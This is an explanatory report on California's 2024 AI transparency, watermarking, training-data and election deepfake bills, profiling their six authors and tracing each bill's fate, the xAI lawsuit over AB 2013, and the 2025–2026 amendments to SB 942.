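# Authors of California's 2024 AI transparency, watermarking and election deepfake bills

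## The six bills, their authors and what became of each

In 2024 six members of the California Legislature, all Democrats, each authored a bill on disclosure or deception in generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, video or audio resembling the data it learned from. Jacqui Irwin's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of that data. Josh Becker's SB 942 and Buffy Wicks's AB 3211 both dealt with marking AI-made images, video and audio so that viewers, or at least software, could recognize them. Two bills concerned election deepfakes, which are realistic fake footage or audio of real people. Marc Berman's AB 2655 put duties on the large platforms where deepfakes spread, and Gail Pellerin's AB 2839 targeted the people who distribute them. Bill Dodd's SB 896 covers the state government's own use of generative AI.

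Governor Gavin Newsom signed five of the six bills, and Wicks's died in the Senate. A federal district court has since struck down both election laws, a challenge to Irwin's law is on appeal, and the Legislature rewrote Becker's in 2026.

### From bill to law

A California bill starts in either the 80-member Assembly ("AB") or the 40-member Senate ("SB"). The member who introduces it is its author and steers it from then on. Policy committees hear it first. If it would cost the state money, it also goes to that house's Appropriations Committee, where many bills fail. A bill that passes its committees goes to a vote of the whole house. If it passes there, it goes through the same stages in the other house, and the first house must agree to any amendments. A house can also move a bill awaiting its floor vote to the inactive file, a list of measures set aside without a vote. Members can bring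 a bill back from the list, but it fails if it is still there when the two-year session ends.

Once both houses pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The secretary of state then files the new law under a chapter number, a step called chaptering. Most laws take effect on the following January 1, though a law can set a later date for its requirements to begin.

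| Bill | Author | Subject | Outcome | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2655 | Marc Berman | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Signed | September 17, 2024 | A federal district court struck it down |
| AB 2839 | Gail Pellerin | Distribution of election deepfakes | Signed | September 17, 2024 | A federal district court struck it down |
| SB 942 | Josh Becker | Labels, hidden marks and a detection tool for AI-made media | Signed | September 19, 2024 | Law, as rewritten in September 2026 |
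| AB 2013 | Jacqui Irwin | Public summaries of training data | Signed | September 28, 2024 | A challenge is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states |
| SB 896 | Bill Dodd | State agencies' use of generative AI | Signed | September 29, 2024 | Law |
| AB 3211 | Buffy Wicks | Provenance data and labels for AI-made media | Died in the Senate | August 31, 2024 | Never became law |

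Newsom signed SB 942 no later than September 19. *SB 942* (2024), an entry in CalMatters' database of state legislation, shows that the secretary of state chaptered the bill that day, and chaptering comes after the signature, so the September 20 signing date in some accounts is wrong. The version he signed set January 1, 2026 as the day its duties would begin. On September 30, 2026, he signed another bill to strengthen the act, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

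AB 3211 reached the Senate floor, but the full Senate never voted on it. On August 31, 2024, the last day for passing bills that year, it was moved to the inactive file at the request of Senator Lena Gonzalez (CalMatters, *AB 3211*, 2024).

### The 2024 session

Newsom signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, according to *AB 2013*, a note on Irwin's bill by the law firm Perkins Coie. Other counts reach 18, depending on what qualifies as an AI bill. Most of the publicity went to Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm. Google and Meta argued that its requirements would hinder fast-moving companies and discourage code sharing. A KQED review of the session, published before the veto, listed Becker's and Dodd's bills among the year's "sleeper hits", more targeted measures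 that passed with much less notice. The Legislature also sent Newsom a third election bill, alongside Berman's and Pellerin's, requiring political campaigns to disclose AI in their advertising.

The same review includes an interview with Gerard de Graaf, who directed the European Union's office in San Francisco. He had been visiting the legislators behind three California bills in the hope of bringing state law into line with the EU's AI Act. The bills were SB 1047, Wicks's AB 3211, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, which targeted discriminatory AI. He thought the three together would do most of what the European law sets out to do. None of them became law. Bauer-Kahan withdrew hers after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment alone. California ended 2024 with many specific AI laws but without the three broad ones that European officials had most wanted.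 The five signed bills here are among the specific ones, although SB 942 does some of what AB 3211 would have done.

### The authors

Five of the six authors represented districts in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, home to much of the AI industry. The sixth, Jacqui Irwin, represents the 42nd Assembly District, which covers parts of Ventura and Los Angeles Counties. She has a degree in systems engineering and worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Lab before she went into local politics in Thousand Oaks, according to her office's *Biography*. In the Assembly she has chaired a select committee on cybersecurity and sat on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. She also co-chairs a task force on AI, privacy and cybersecurity at the National Conference of State Legislatures. TechNet, a technology industry lobbying group, has named her Assemblymember of the Year.

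Irwin won the 26th Congressional District seat in November 2026, as Orozco (2026) reported for the radio station KCLU in *Salud Carbajal wins reelection in 24th Congressional District*. Deborah Klein Lopez won the Assembly seat that Irwin is giving up, according to Orozco's *Gregg Hart, Steve Bennett win reelection to State Assembly* (2026).

Becker was chief executive of Lex Machina, a legal technology company that analyzes court records, and has a law degree and an M.B.A. from Stanford, according to Ballotpedia's *Josh Becker*. He was first elected to the Senate in November 2020, and his current term runs until December 2028. His district, the 13th, covers most of San Mateo County and the north of Santa Clara County, including much of Silicon Valley. He still works on AI, and his office scheduled two online "AI Accountability Forums" for late October 2026, one on the risks of AI and the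 other on safety research.

Berman and Pellerin, who carried the election bills, have both chaired the Assembly Elections Committee. Berman, a former attorney and Palo Alto city councilman, entered the Assembly after the 2016 election and led the committee for his first five years there. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *Biography* lists protecting voters from deceptive deepfakes among his work as chair, so he had worked on the problem before AB 2655. He represents the 23rd District, which overlaps with Becker's part of Silicon Valley, and now chairs the Business and Professions Committee while keeping a seat on Elections. He has also legislated on technology outside elections with AB 1864, on companies that make gene synthesis equipment, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. Berman's current term, like those of all other Assembly members, ends on December 7, 2026, according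 to Ballotpedia's *Marc Berman*.

Pellerin was the chief elections official of Santa Cruz County from 1993 until she retired in December 2020, and she won the 28th Assembly District seat in 2022, according to the Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's *Biography*. Before working in county government, she was a newspaper reporter and worked on political campaigns. Speaker Robert Rivas appointed her chair of the Assembly Elections Committee in the summer of 2023, citing her experience as a county clerk, according to the Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's *Assemblymember Pellerin Appointed Chair of the Assembly Elections Committee* (2023). GovBuddy's directory entry *Gail Pellerin* still listed her as chair in late November 2026.

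Buffy Wicks, whose bill failed, had the most powerful post of the six authors. She has been in the Assembly since 2018 and became chair of its Appropriations Committee in late 2023, a post she still held in 2026. According to CalMatters' *Buffy Wicks*, the appointment made her one of the most powerful Democrats in the Assembly. Her power does not extend to the Senate, which has its own Appropriations Committee and floor calendar. She represents the 14th District, which runs from Oakland to Richmond and includes Berkeley. She became known as an organizer for Barack Obama and then for her work on housing as a legislator. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Biography* also lists children's online safety among her concerns.

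Dodd is the only one of the six who has left office altogether. A former Napa County supervisor who had run a water-treatment business, he represented the 3rd Senate District, around Napa and Solano Counties, from 2016. In 2023, the year before SB 896, he carried Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, a statement of principles on AI that his office called the first state resolution drafted by AI. SB 896 followed up on it, according to his office's release in the Carmichael Times, *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024). Term limits prevented him from running again, as KQED's *State Senate, District 3* noted. He left on December 2, 2024, a little over two months after Newsom signed SB 896, and Christopher Cabaldon was sworn in as his successor the same day, according to the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon's *Press Releases*.

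### What the technical terms mean

The bill text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024) defines generative AI as a system that can generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that imitates the structure and characteristics of the data used to train the system. A spam filter also learns from data, but it falls outside the definition because it only sorts messages. Legislators can demand disclosure about the training data, as in Irwin's bill, or about the generated content, as in the bills of Becker and Wicks.

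"Deepfake" has a narrower meaning in California law than in conversation. According to CalMatters' entry on SB 942, existing law defines a deepfake as audio or visual content, generated or manipulated with AI, that falsely appears authentic and shows people seeming to say or do things they did not say or do, without their consent. An AI-made picture of an imaginary street is therefore synthetic content but not a deepfake. The election laws use a different term, "materially deceptive content".

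Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it has changed. A camera or image generator can write this record when it creates the picture, and editing software can add to it later. If the maker signs the record cryptographically, anyone with the right software can check whether somebody has tampered with it. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and some websites remove it when a user uploads the file.

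A watermark here is a pattern in the content itself. The generator shifts pixels or sound waves by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a detector programmed with the pattern can find it. Watermarks tend to survive copying better than attached records, but they hold less information and a determined person can often damage them, so the two methods work well together. Neither can show that a picture is truthful, and a missing mark proves little, because the image may have come from an ordinary camera or from a generator whose maker never added one.

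### What the legal terms mean

The lawsuits over these bills rest largely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have long held that it also limits the government's power to compel speech, such as by requiring someone to publish a statement or attach a label. A company can challenge such a law because it objects to the message or to having to deliver one at all. In principle, nearly every disclosure rule is open to this challenge, including the requirement to list ingredients on food packaging.

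Most such rules survive because courts give less protection to commercial speech, which at its core is advertising and other speech proposing a sale. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement reasonably relates to a legitimate purpose and does not burden them unduly. Much can therefore depend on whether a judge sees a summary of training data as something like a product label, which the state can defend fairly easily, or as an order to speak on a matter of public dispute, which is much harder to defend.

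How hard a law is to defend in court depends on the level of scrutiny, the test that the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Judges usually apply this test when a law singles out speech because of its content, and few laws pass it. Political speech has especially strong protection, and even false statements keep some, which is a serious difficulty for any law against deceptive election videos. Under intermediate scrutiny, common in commercial speech cases, the state must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law, but it does not have to prove that no less restrictive method would have worked.

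A preliminary injunction is less final than a summary judgment. It blocks enforcement of a law while the case continues. The challenger must persuade the judge that it will probably win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Because the decision is partly a prediction of who will win, a company that is denied an injunction may still win the case. Summary judgment decides a claim without a trial, when the important facts are undisputed and only legal questions remain. A state that loses at summary judgment has lost that claim in that court and must appeal to change the result.

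## Telling the public about training data and state use of AI (AB 2013 and SB 896)

AB 2013 and SB 896 give Californians information about generative AI that they would otherwise rarely see. Both laws are in force, though Elon Musk's company xAI is asking the Ninth Circuit to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against the company.

### Who must publish, and when

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines "developer" broadly, as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that builds an AI system for the public or substantially modifies one. The definition excludes a company that makes a tool only for its own affiliates and a hospital whose tool is only for its medical staff. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law sets no minimum size for developers and has no general exemption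 for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A small firm that retrains somebody else's model and offers the result to the public can therefore be a developer.

AB 2013 covers generative AI released on or after January 1, 2022, whether or not users pay for it. Developers had until January 1, 2026 to post their first training data documentation, including for older systems still on offer, such as a chatbot launched in 2023. Since then they have had to post it before each new release and each "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Retraining and fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset) can both count, but a routine bug fix doesn't.

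The law also defines "training" broadly to include testing and validating a system, so it covers the data a developer uses to check a model's performance as well as the data the model learned from.

### What the summary must contain

The developer posts the documentation on its own website. It must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind the system, covering 12 topics:

1. the datasets' sources or owners
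2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or, for changing datasets, an estimate
4. the types of data points, or the types of labels if the data has labels
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
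8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection, with a notice if collection is continuing
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which is artificial data modeled on real data

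Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer may be able to answer them with little more than a yes or no. But the law does not specify how much detail a high-level summary needs, and it introduces the list with "including, but not limited to". A developer could cover all 12 topics and still be unsure that it had done enough.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft in the national airspace or protecting security and integrity, such as by detecting intrusions. It also exempts systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes that are available only to a federal entity. It has no exemption for trade secrets.

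AB 2013 does not contain a penalty. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue over unlawful business practices. An Assembly committee identified that route while the bill was pending, and the state Justice Department has since requested money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures, as Popular AI reported. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement as of January 2026.

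### Irwin's case for the bill, and the industry's against it

In a statement quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, Irwin said that companies were adopting AI faster than consumers were coming to trust it. She said people had fair questions about how developers made these systems and whether they were better than what they replaced. Transparency should start with training data, she argued, because it was the foundation of these systems. She said consumers could use the summaries to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with rivals, or take precautions against its weaknesses. The committee's staff added other purposes, including finding bias and exposing privacy and copyright problems.

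Irwin sponsored AB 2013 herself, without an outside group. Supporters included the California Labor Federation, Oakland Privacy and the Concept Art Association. Banks, insurers, the California Chamber of Commerce and most of the technology lobby opposed it. A coalition including TechNet wanted the bill to apply only to high-risk AI, arguing that disclosures about low-risk systems would burden businesses for little public benefit. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, warned that the disclosures could reveal business strategies. It also complained that the phrase "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what to publish. The phrase stayed in the bill and later came up again in court.

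The industry did get a narrower law. The June version covered all AI and required developers to disclose sample values from their datasets and the dates they last used the data. The final version dropped both requirements and covers only generative AI. TechNet had requested a limit that would exclude low-risk systems, but the law still covers those that are generative. The narrower scope also took away some of what the Labor Federation wanted. Its main worry was AI that decides whom to hire or how well an employee is performing, and the law doesn't cover a system that only scores job applicants without generating content.

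The Legislature eased the requirements for older systems by adding the 2022 cutoff, but it also tightened them by dropping a provision that would have let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on information reasonably available to them.

### What an illustrator can learn from the summaries

Popular AI looked at what OpenAI's and xAI's training data summaries offer someone like an illustrator who wants to know whether either company trained a model on one of her drawings. OpenAI describes its systems together and sorts their data into broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. The summary from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

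If her drawing has been on a public website for years, it could be in either company's public data. But the phrase "public internet data" doesn't identify every page a developer copied or kept. The developer may have missed the site, or removed the drawing as a duplicate. Learning that a dataset contains copyrighted work wouldn't help her much either, because most recent drawings online are under copyright. And she can't learn which model to ask about from a description that covers all OpenAI's systems together.

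A more specific summary could help her. If it named a dataset open to inspection, she could search it for her drawing, and if it showed that collection ended before she published the drawing, she could probably rule that dataset out. A searchable list of individual works would show whether hers was used, but none of the 12 topics expressly requires one. Broad categories may be of some use for comparing products, the purpose Irwin described, but they are much less useful to an artist looking for evidence of copying.

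### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day xAI posted its own summary as a precaution, saying that it revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing.

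xAI's fullest statement of its arguments in the trial court is *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which its lawyers filed on January 16. They argued that the law takes property without compensation, compels speech and is too vague to follow. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles heard argument on February 23 and denied the injunction on March 4.

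Bernal did reject California's attempt to end the case early by arguing that xAI had no standing, meaning no injury that would entitle it to sue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found a credible risk of enforcement because xAI had complied only in part and the state would not rule out acting against it.

#### The takings claim

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be such property. xAI claimed that the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets. The company argued that a rival that learned of a new source would acquire it too, and xAI would lose its advantage.

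xAI offered two theories. It argued first that the law is an outright taking, because a trade secret's value lies in excluding others, which is no longer possible once the secret is published. The second theory relies on a balancing test, in which courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI said it began developing models in early 2023, before Irwin introduced her bill, and had no reason to expect such a rule.

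California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But a company has to identify its secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in its field, and xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, according to PPC Land, and did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

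Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explained why a summary might not reveal a trade secret. For example, if xAI had invented a better rule for filtering data, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He knew of no case in which a company had won on the outright-taking theory for trade secrets. The law's reach back to 2022 gives xAI a stronger argument. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in the state, but a company can't now decide to stay out of a market it entered years ago.

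#### The speech claim

xAI argued that the law forces it to speak about particular subjects and must therefore pass strict scrutiny. It relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that applied strict scrutiny to a California law on social media companies' content-moderation reports. It also saw discrimination by viewpoint in the exemptions for security, aviation and defense, and in the aim of exposing biased data. Even under a milder test, it said, the law would fail, because consumers care about how a model performs and only competitors can make use of details about datasets.

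The state answered that the law covers only factual and commercial information. Bernal agreed that this was probably commercial speech, even though a training-data summary is not an advertisement. He reasoned that the summaries inform people about a product they might use, according to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for instance, might want to know whether its training included medical data.

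The argument about bias did not persuade him. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", which came from the Labor Federation's letter of support and not from a legislator. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had themselves written that transparency helps people find and reduce bias, so xAI's account of the purpose had some basis in the legislative record. The law places no limits on data or outputs, though, and xAI has the harder task of showing that wanting buyers to know about bias amounts to telling a company what its model should say.

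The most lenient test Bernal could have applied, from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. He said he might be inclined to put these summaries in that category, but the Supreme Court had seldom used the test outside misleading advertising, and he applied intermediate scrutiny instead. He thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he left open whether evidence might show that they help very little or that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which fell short of the likelihood that an injunction requires.

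#### The vagueness claim

A law can violate due process if people can't tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", and that it couldn't know whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The law also refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could include much more material.

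The state said that the law gives enough guidance, and Bernal largely agreed. He reasoned that the 12 topics make "high-level summary" clearer, that an open-ended list can still be clear enough, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" in its complaint without apparent difficulty. He put off deciding how training differs from development until there was evidence about how the industry uses those words. He also declined to decide how the law treats systems licensed from other developers, because xAI had not alleged that it has any. He treated xAI as challenging the law only as it applied to the company, although xAI had also argued in its motion that the law was vague on its face.

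xAI's vagueness claim is in tension with its takings claim, because it is hard to show that the law demands trade secrets if nobody can tell how much detail it demands. An enforcement action over a general summary like OpenAI's would help xAI show that the law requires trade secrets, and official acceptance of such summaries would make that harder.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. In its opening brief in May 2026 the company called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta's brief in July described the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In September xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what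 data to collect.

Groups that were not parties to the case filed amicus briefs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summaries to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, which Bernal had not applied. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, also sided with the state. In its summary of the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute favors relaxed review for laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. It argued that xAI had not shown an undue burden on its speech.

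At the argument on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. Almost any fact about a product could interest some buyer, so the commercial-speech theory needs a limit. Bernal had touched on this problem, noting that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial enough interest.

The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and developers must keep posting summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, but the court's choice of test could affect other laws. Sokhansanj pointed out that if courts confined *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising, as xAI has urged, other AI transparency laws would become easier to challenge, as would disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

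### SB 896 and the state's own use of AI

Dodd's bill, SB 896, grew out of Executive Order N-12-23, which Newsom signed in September 2023. The order directed state agencies to study the benefits and risks of generative AI, prepare rules for buying it, and analyze threats to energy infrastructure. The first report on benefits and risks came out that November. SB 896 put parts of this program into statute, so a later governor would need the Legislature to undo them. Dodd argued that AI could improve public services and that the state needed guardrails on its own use of it.

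The act requires the Department of Technology to update the 2023 report as needed to reflect significant developments. The Office of Emergency Services must analyze, "as appropriate", the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties, and give the Legislature a high-level summary. Those qualifications leave the agencies much control over when they do this work.

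When a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, it must disclose that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human employee. This is the duty most residents are likely to notice. The disclaimer appears at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. Because the state is labeling its own messages, these disclaimers don't raise the compelled-speech problem at issue in xAI's case.

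The bill Dodd introduced in January 2024 would also have required agencies to evaluate the risks of automated decision systems, such as those that help decide who qualifies for a benefit, before adopting them. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. SB 896 therefore requires a disclaimer when an agency uses AI to write to an applicant, but it doesn't require a risk evaluation of a system that helps decide the application.

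## Marking AI-generated images, video and audio (SB 942 and AB 3211)

SB 896 requires state agencies to label their own AI messages, but most AI-made pictures and recordings come from private companies' tools and reach people through online platforms. Becker's SB 942 put duties on the companies that make popular generators. Wicks's AB 3211 also covered platforms, cameras and recorders. Her bill failed in 2024, but she and Becker have since added much of it to SB 942.

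### SB 942 as signed

SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), applies to any "covered provider", meaning anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users.

A covered provider had to offer a free tool that assessed whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users could upload the file or paste a link to it. The tool also had to show any provenance data it found about the system that made the file, but nothing that could identify a person. Other software had to be able to use the tool directly, so that a newsroom, for example, could build it into its own checking system.

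The provider also had to give users the option of a manifest disclosure, a clear label saying that the content is AI-generated. Users could decline it. They had no such choice about the latent disclosure, the hidden mark that software can read. As far as was feasible and reasonable, it had to convey four things, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

1. the provider's name
2. the name and version number of the AI system
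3. the time and date when the system created or altered the content
4. a unique identifier

The mark had to be readable by the provider's own tool and, as far as technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

None of these duties covers text, even though the act's definition of generative AI includes it. A fake news article written by a chatbot needs no mark, but an AI-generated picture that goes with it does.

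Providers that licensed their systems to other companies had to require by contract that the licensees keep the marking function. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Providers faced a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels could sue.

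### Becker's reasons, and what he gave up

Becker argued that people could no longer tell AI-made content from real content, citing deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages. His statement appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that March. He wanted the industry to label its content and provide tools for checking files without a visible label.

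The March version was much broader. It would have made the visible label mandatory and applied it to text as well as images and video. Providers would also have had to register with the Department of Technology and pay a fee, and the department would have published a list of their detection tools. Only the attorney general could have sued, so the final act has stronger enforcement.

TechNet and other industry groups objected that no program could watermark text. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, supported the labels but opposed the detection tools and the registry. It said one popular detector had flagged parts of the US Constitution as likely AI-written, and it feared that such tools would often wrongly flag the work of people writing in their second language. These detectors rely on writing style. The final act largely avoids that problem because it leaves out text and relies on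 marks that the provider has added.

The registry was also dropped from the bill. By the time Newsom signed it, Oakland Privacy supported the bill and nobody opposed it, according to Senator Josh Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*. Becker had given up the parts his critics disliked most, including the only label that every viewer would have seen.

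### AB 3211's wider plan

Wicks started with a three-step plan, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). AI makers would mark artificial content as artificial, cameras and recorders would be able to mark real content as real, and platforms would show users both marks. She said this would reduce financial scams, nonconsensual intimate images, and disinformation about elections and public health.

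Marking real content addresses a problem that SB 942 did not. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on video can say it is fake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". A mark from the camera would help the person who filmed the scene answer that claim.

The last version of the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) covered any publicly available generator that could produce realistic images, video or audio, with no minimum number of users. The maker had to attach provenance data that was difficult to remove. The most important item in that data was that the content was synthetic, which SB 942's list of four items did not expressly include. Makers also had to test whether people could remove their marks or add false ones to real material.

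AB 3211 would have required new cameras, phones and recorders to offer users an option to attach provenance data. Manufacturers would also have had to offer an update for older devices where that was feasible and secure. Platforms with at least two million monthly users in California would have had to label synthetic content using the provenance data they detected, and to label an upload as having unknown provenance if they found none. Many ordinary photographs would have carried the "unknown" label, at least until most cameras could mark their pictures. The bill would also have banned tools designed mainly to remove provenance data in ways likely to deceive consumers.

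### How AB 3211 shrank and then stalled

These were what was left of a much more demanding bill. The April 2024 version would have covered text and made platforms disable the accounts of users who posted synthetic content without saying so. It would also have banned the distribution of open-source generators whose watermarking function could be removed. Since people can edit open-source code, this might have ruled out most open-source generators. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million or 5% of a company's global annual revenue, whichever was greater.

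The Assembly passed AB 3211 62–0 on May 22, 2024, with 18 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). Irwin, Berman and Pellerin all voted for it. In the Senate, the bill won all three of its committee votes, by 8–2, 10–2 and 4–2.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy sponsored AB 3211, and the service workers' union SEIU California supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, NetChoice and another technology trade group opposed it, as did Oakland Privacy, which wanted Wicks to concentrate on the most harmful content. The industry groups called the requirements premature. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), they argued that a platform could mark what its own AI tools produced but could not reliably recognize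 the output of another company's tools.

Wicks agreed in June to delay the whole bill until July 2026 and to cut the maximum penalty to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations. Amendments in August cut those figures to $25,000 and $100,000. By then the bill no longer mentioned text or required platforms to search for unmarked synthetic content.

Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the bill. Adobe and Microsoft had already helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for provenance data, and OpenAI had announced that it would attach C2PA data to images made with ChatGPT.

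AB 3211 was ready for a Senate floor vote on August 26. Five days later it went to the inactive file, and the official history doesn't include a reason. The trade groups' opposition and the success of SB 942, which already covered the AI makers' part of the plan, may both have contributed. Nobody has documented either explanation, and because the Senate never voted on the bill, we can't know whether Wicks had the 21 senators she needed.

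### AB 853 brings back the platforms and cameras

Wicks tried again in 2025 with AB 853, which amended Becker's act instead of proposing a separate law. LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists Becker and Assemblymember Rick Zbur as sponsors alongside her. Newsom signed the bill on October 13.

AB 853 postponed the start of SB 942's requirements from January 1 to August 2, 2026, when similar European Union rules took effect. Senator Josh Becker's office announced the start as August 1, but the statutory date is August 2. Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking AI content, who credited the California act with helping them write their own rules. California therefore ended up close to the EU on this subject, even though AB 3211, the bill that European officials had backed, had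 failed.

AB 853, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), revives much of that bill. It requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users about it and let them inspect it. Platforms may not knowingly remove this data, as far as technically feasible. Websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that does not add the required marks.

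AB 853 is stricter than AB 3211 was on new cameras, which must embed a latent disclosure by default. AB 3211 only required manufacturers to offer the option. But under AB 853, manufacturers don't have to update older devices. Wicks also left out AB 3211's "unknown provenance" label and its ban on removal tools.

### The two laws of September 2026

Becker's SB 1000 rewrote the act less than two months after the act took effect. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reported in August that Becker was promoting the new bill while describing the hidden data as a "nutrition list" for content. Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect that day because it was an urgency measure.

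SB 1000's biggest change was to remove the one-million-user threshold. The act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, including a student who puts a small image generator online. SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment that users do not generate. The exemption used to include television, films and streaming, but now covers only video games, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

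Providers no longer have to offer a visible label. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the Legislature reasons that visible and hidden information can conflict, which damages trust. For example, a photograph might be labeled "AI-generated" while its hidden data showed that a camera took it and AI only changed the background. Viewers probably lose little, since anyone who meant to deceive them could already decline the label.

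The latent disclosure must now cover content that the system altered as well as content it created, and must include a fifth item indicating whether the content was created or altered. A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. It does much the same job, but a provider can now direct users to another company's compatible tool, which should help small developers. The tool can reveal a person's personal information only with their express consent. Becker's office had said in August that the public would often be able to learn who created a piece of content, but in most cases people will learn only which company's system produced it.

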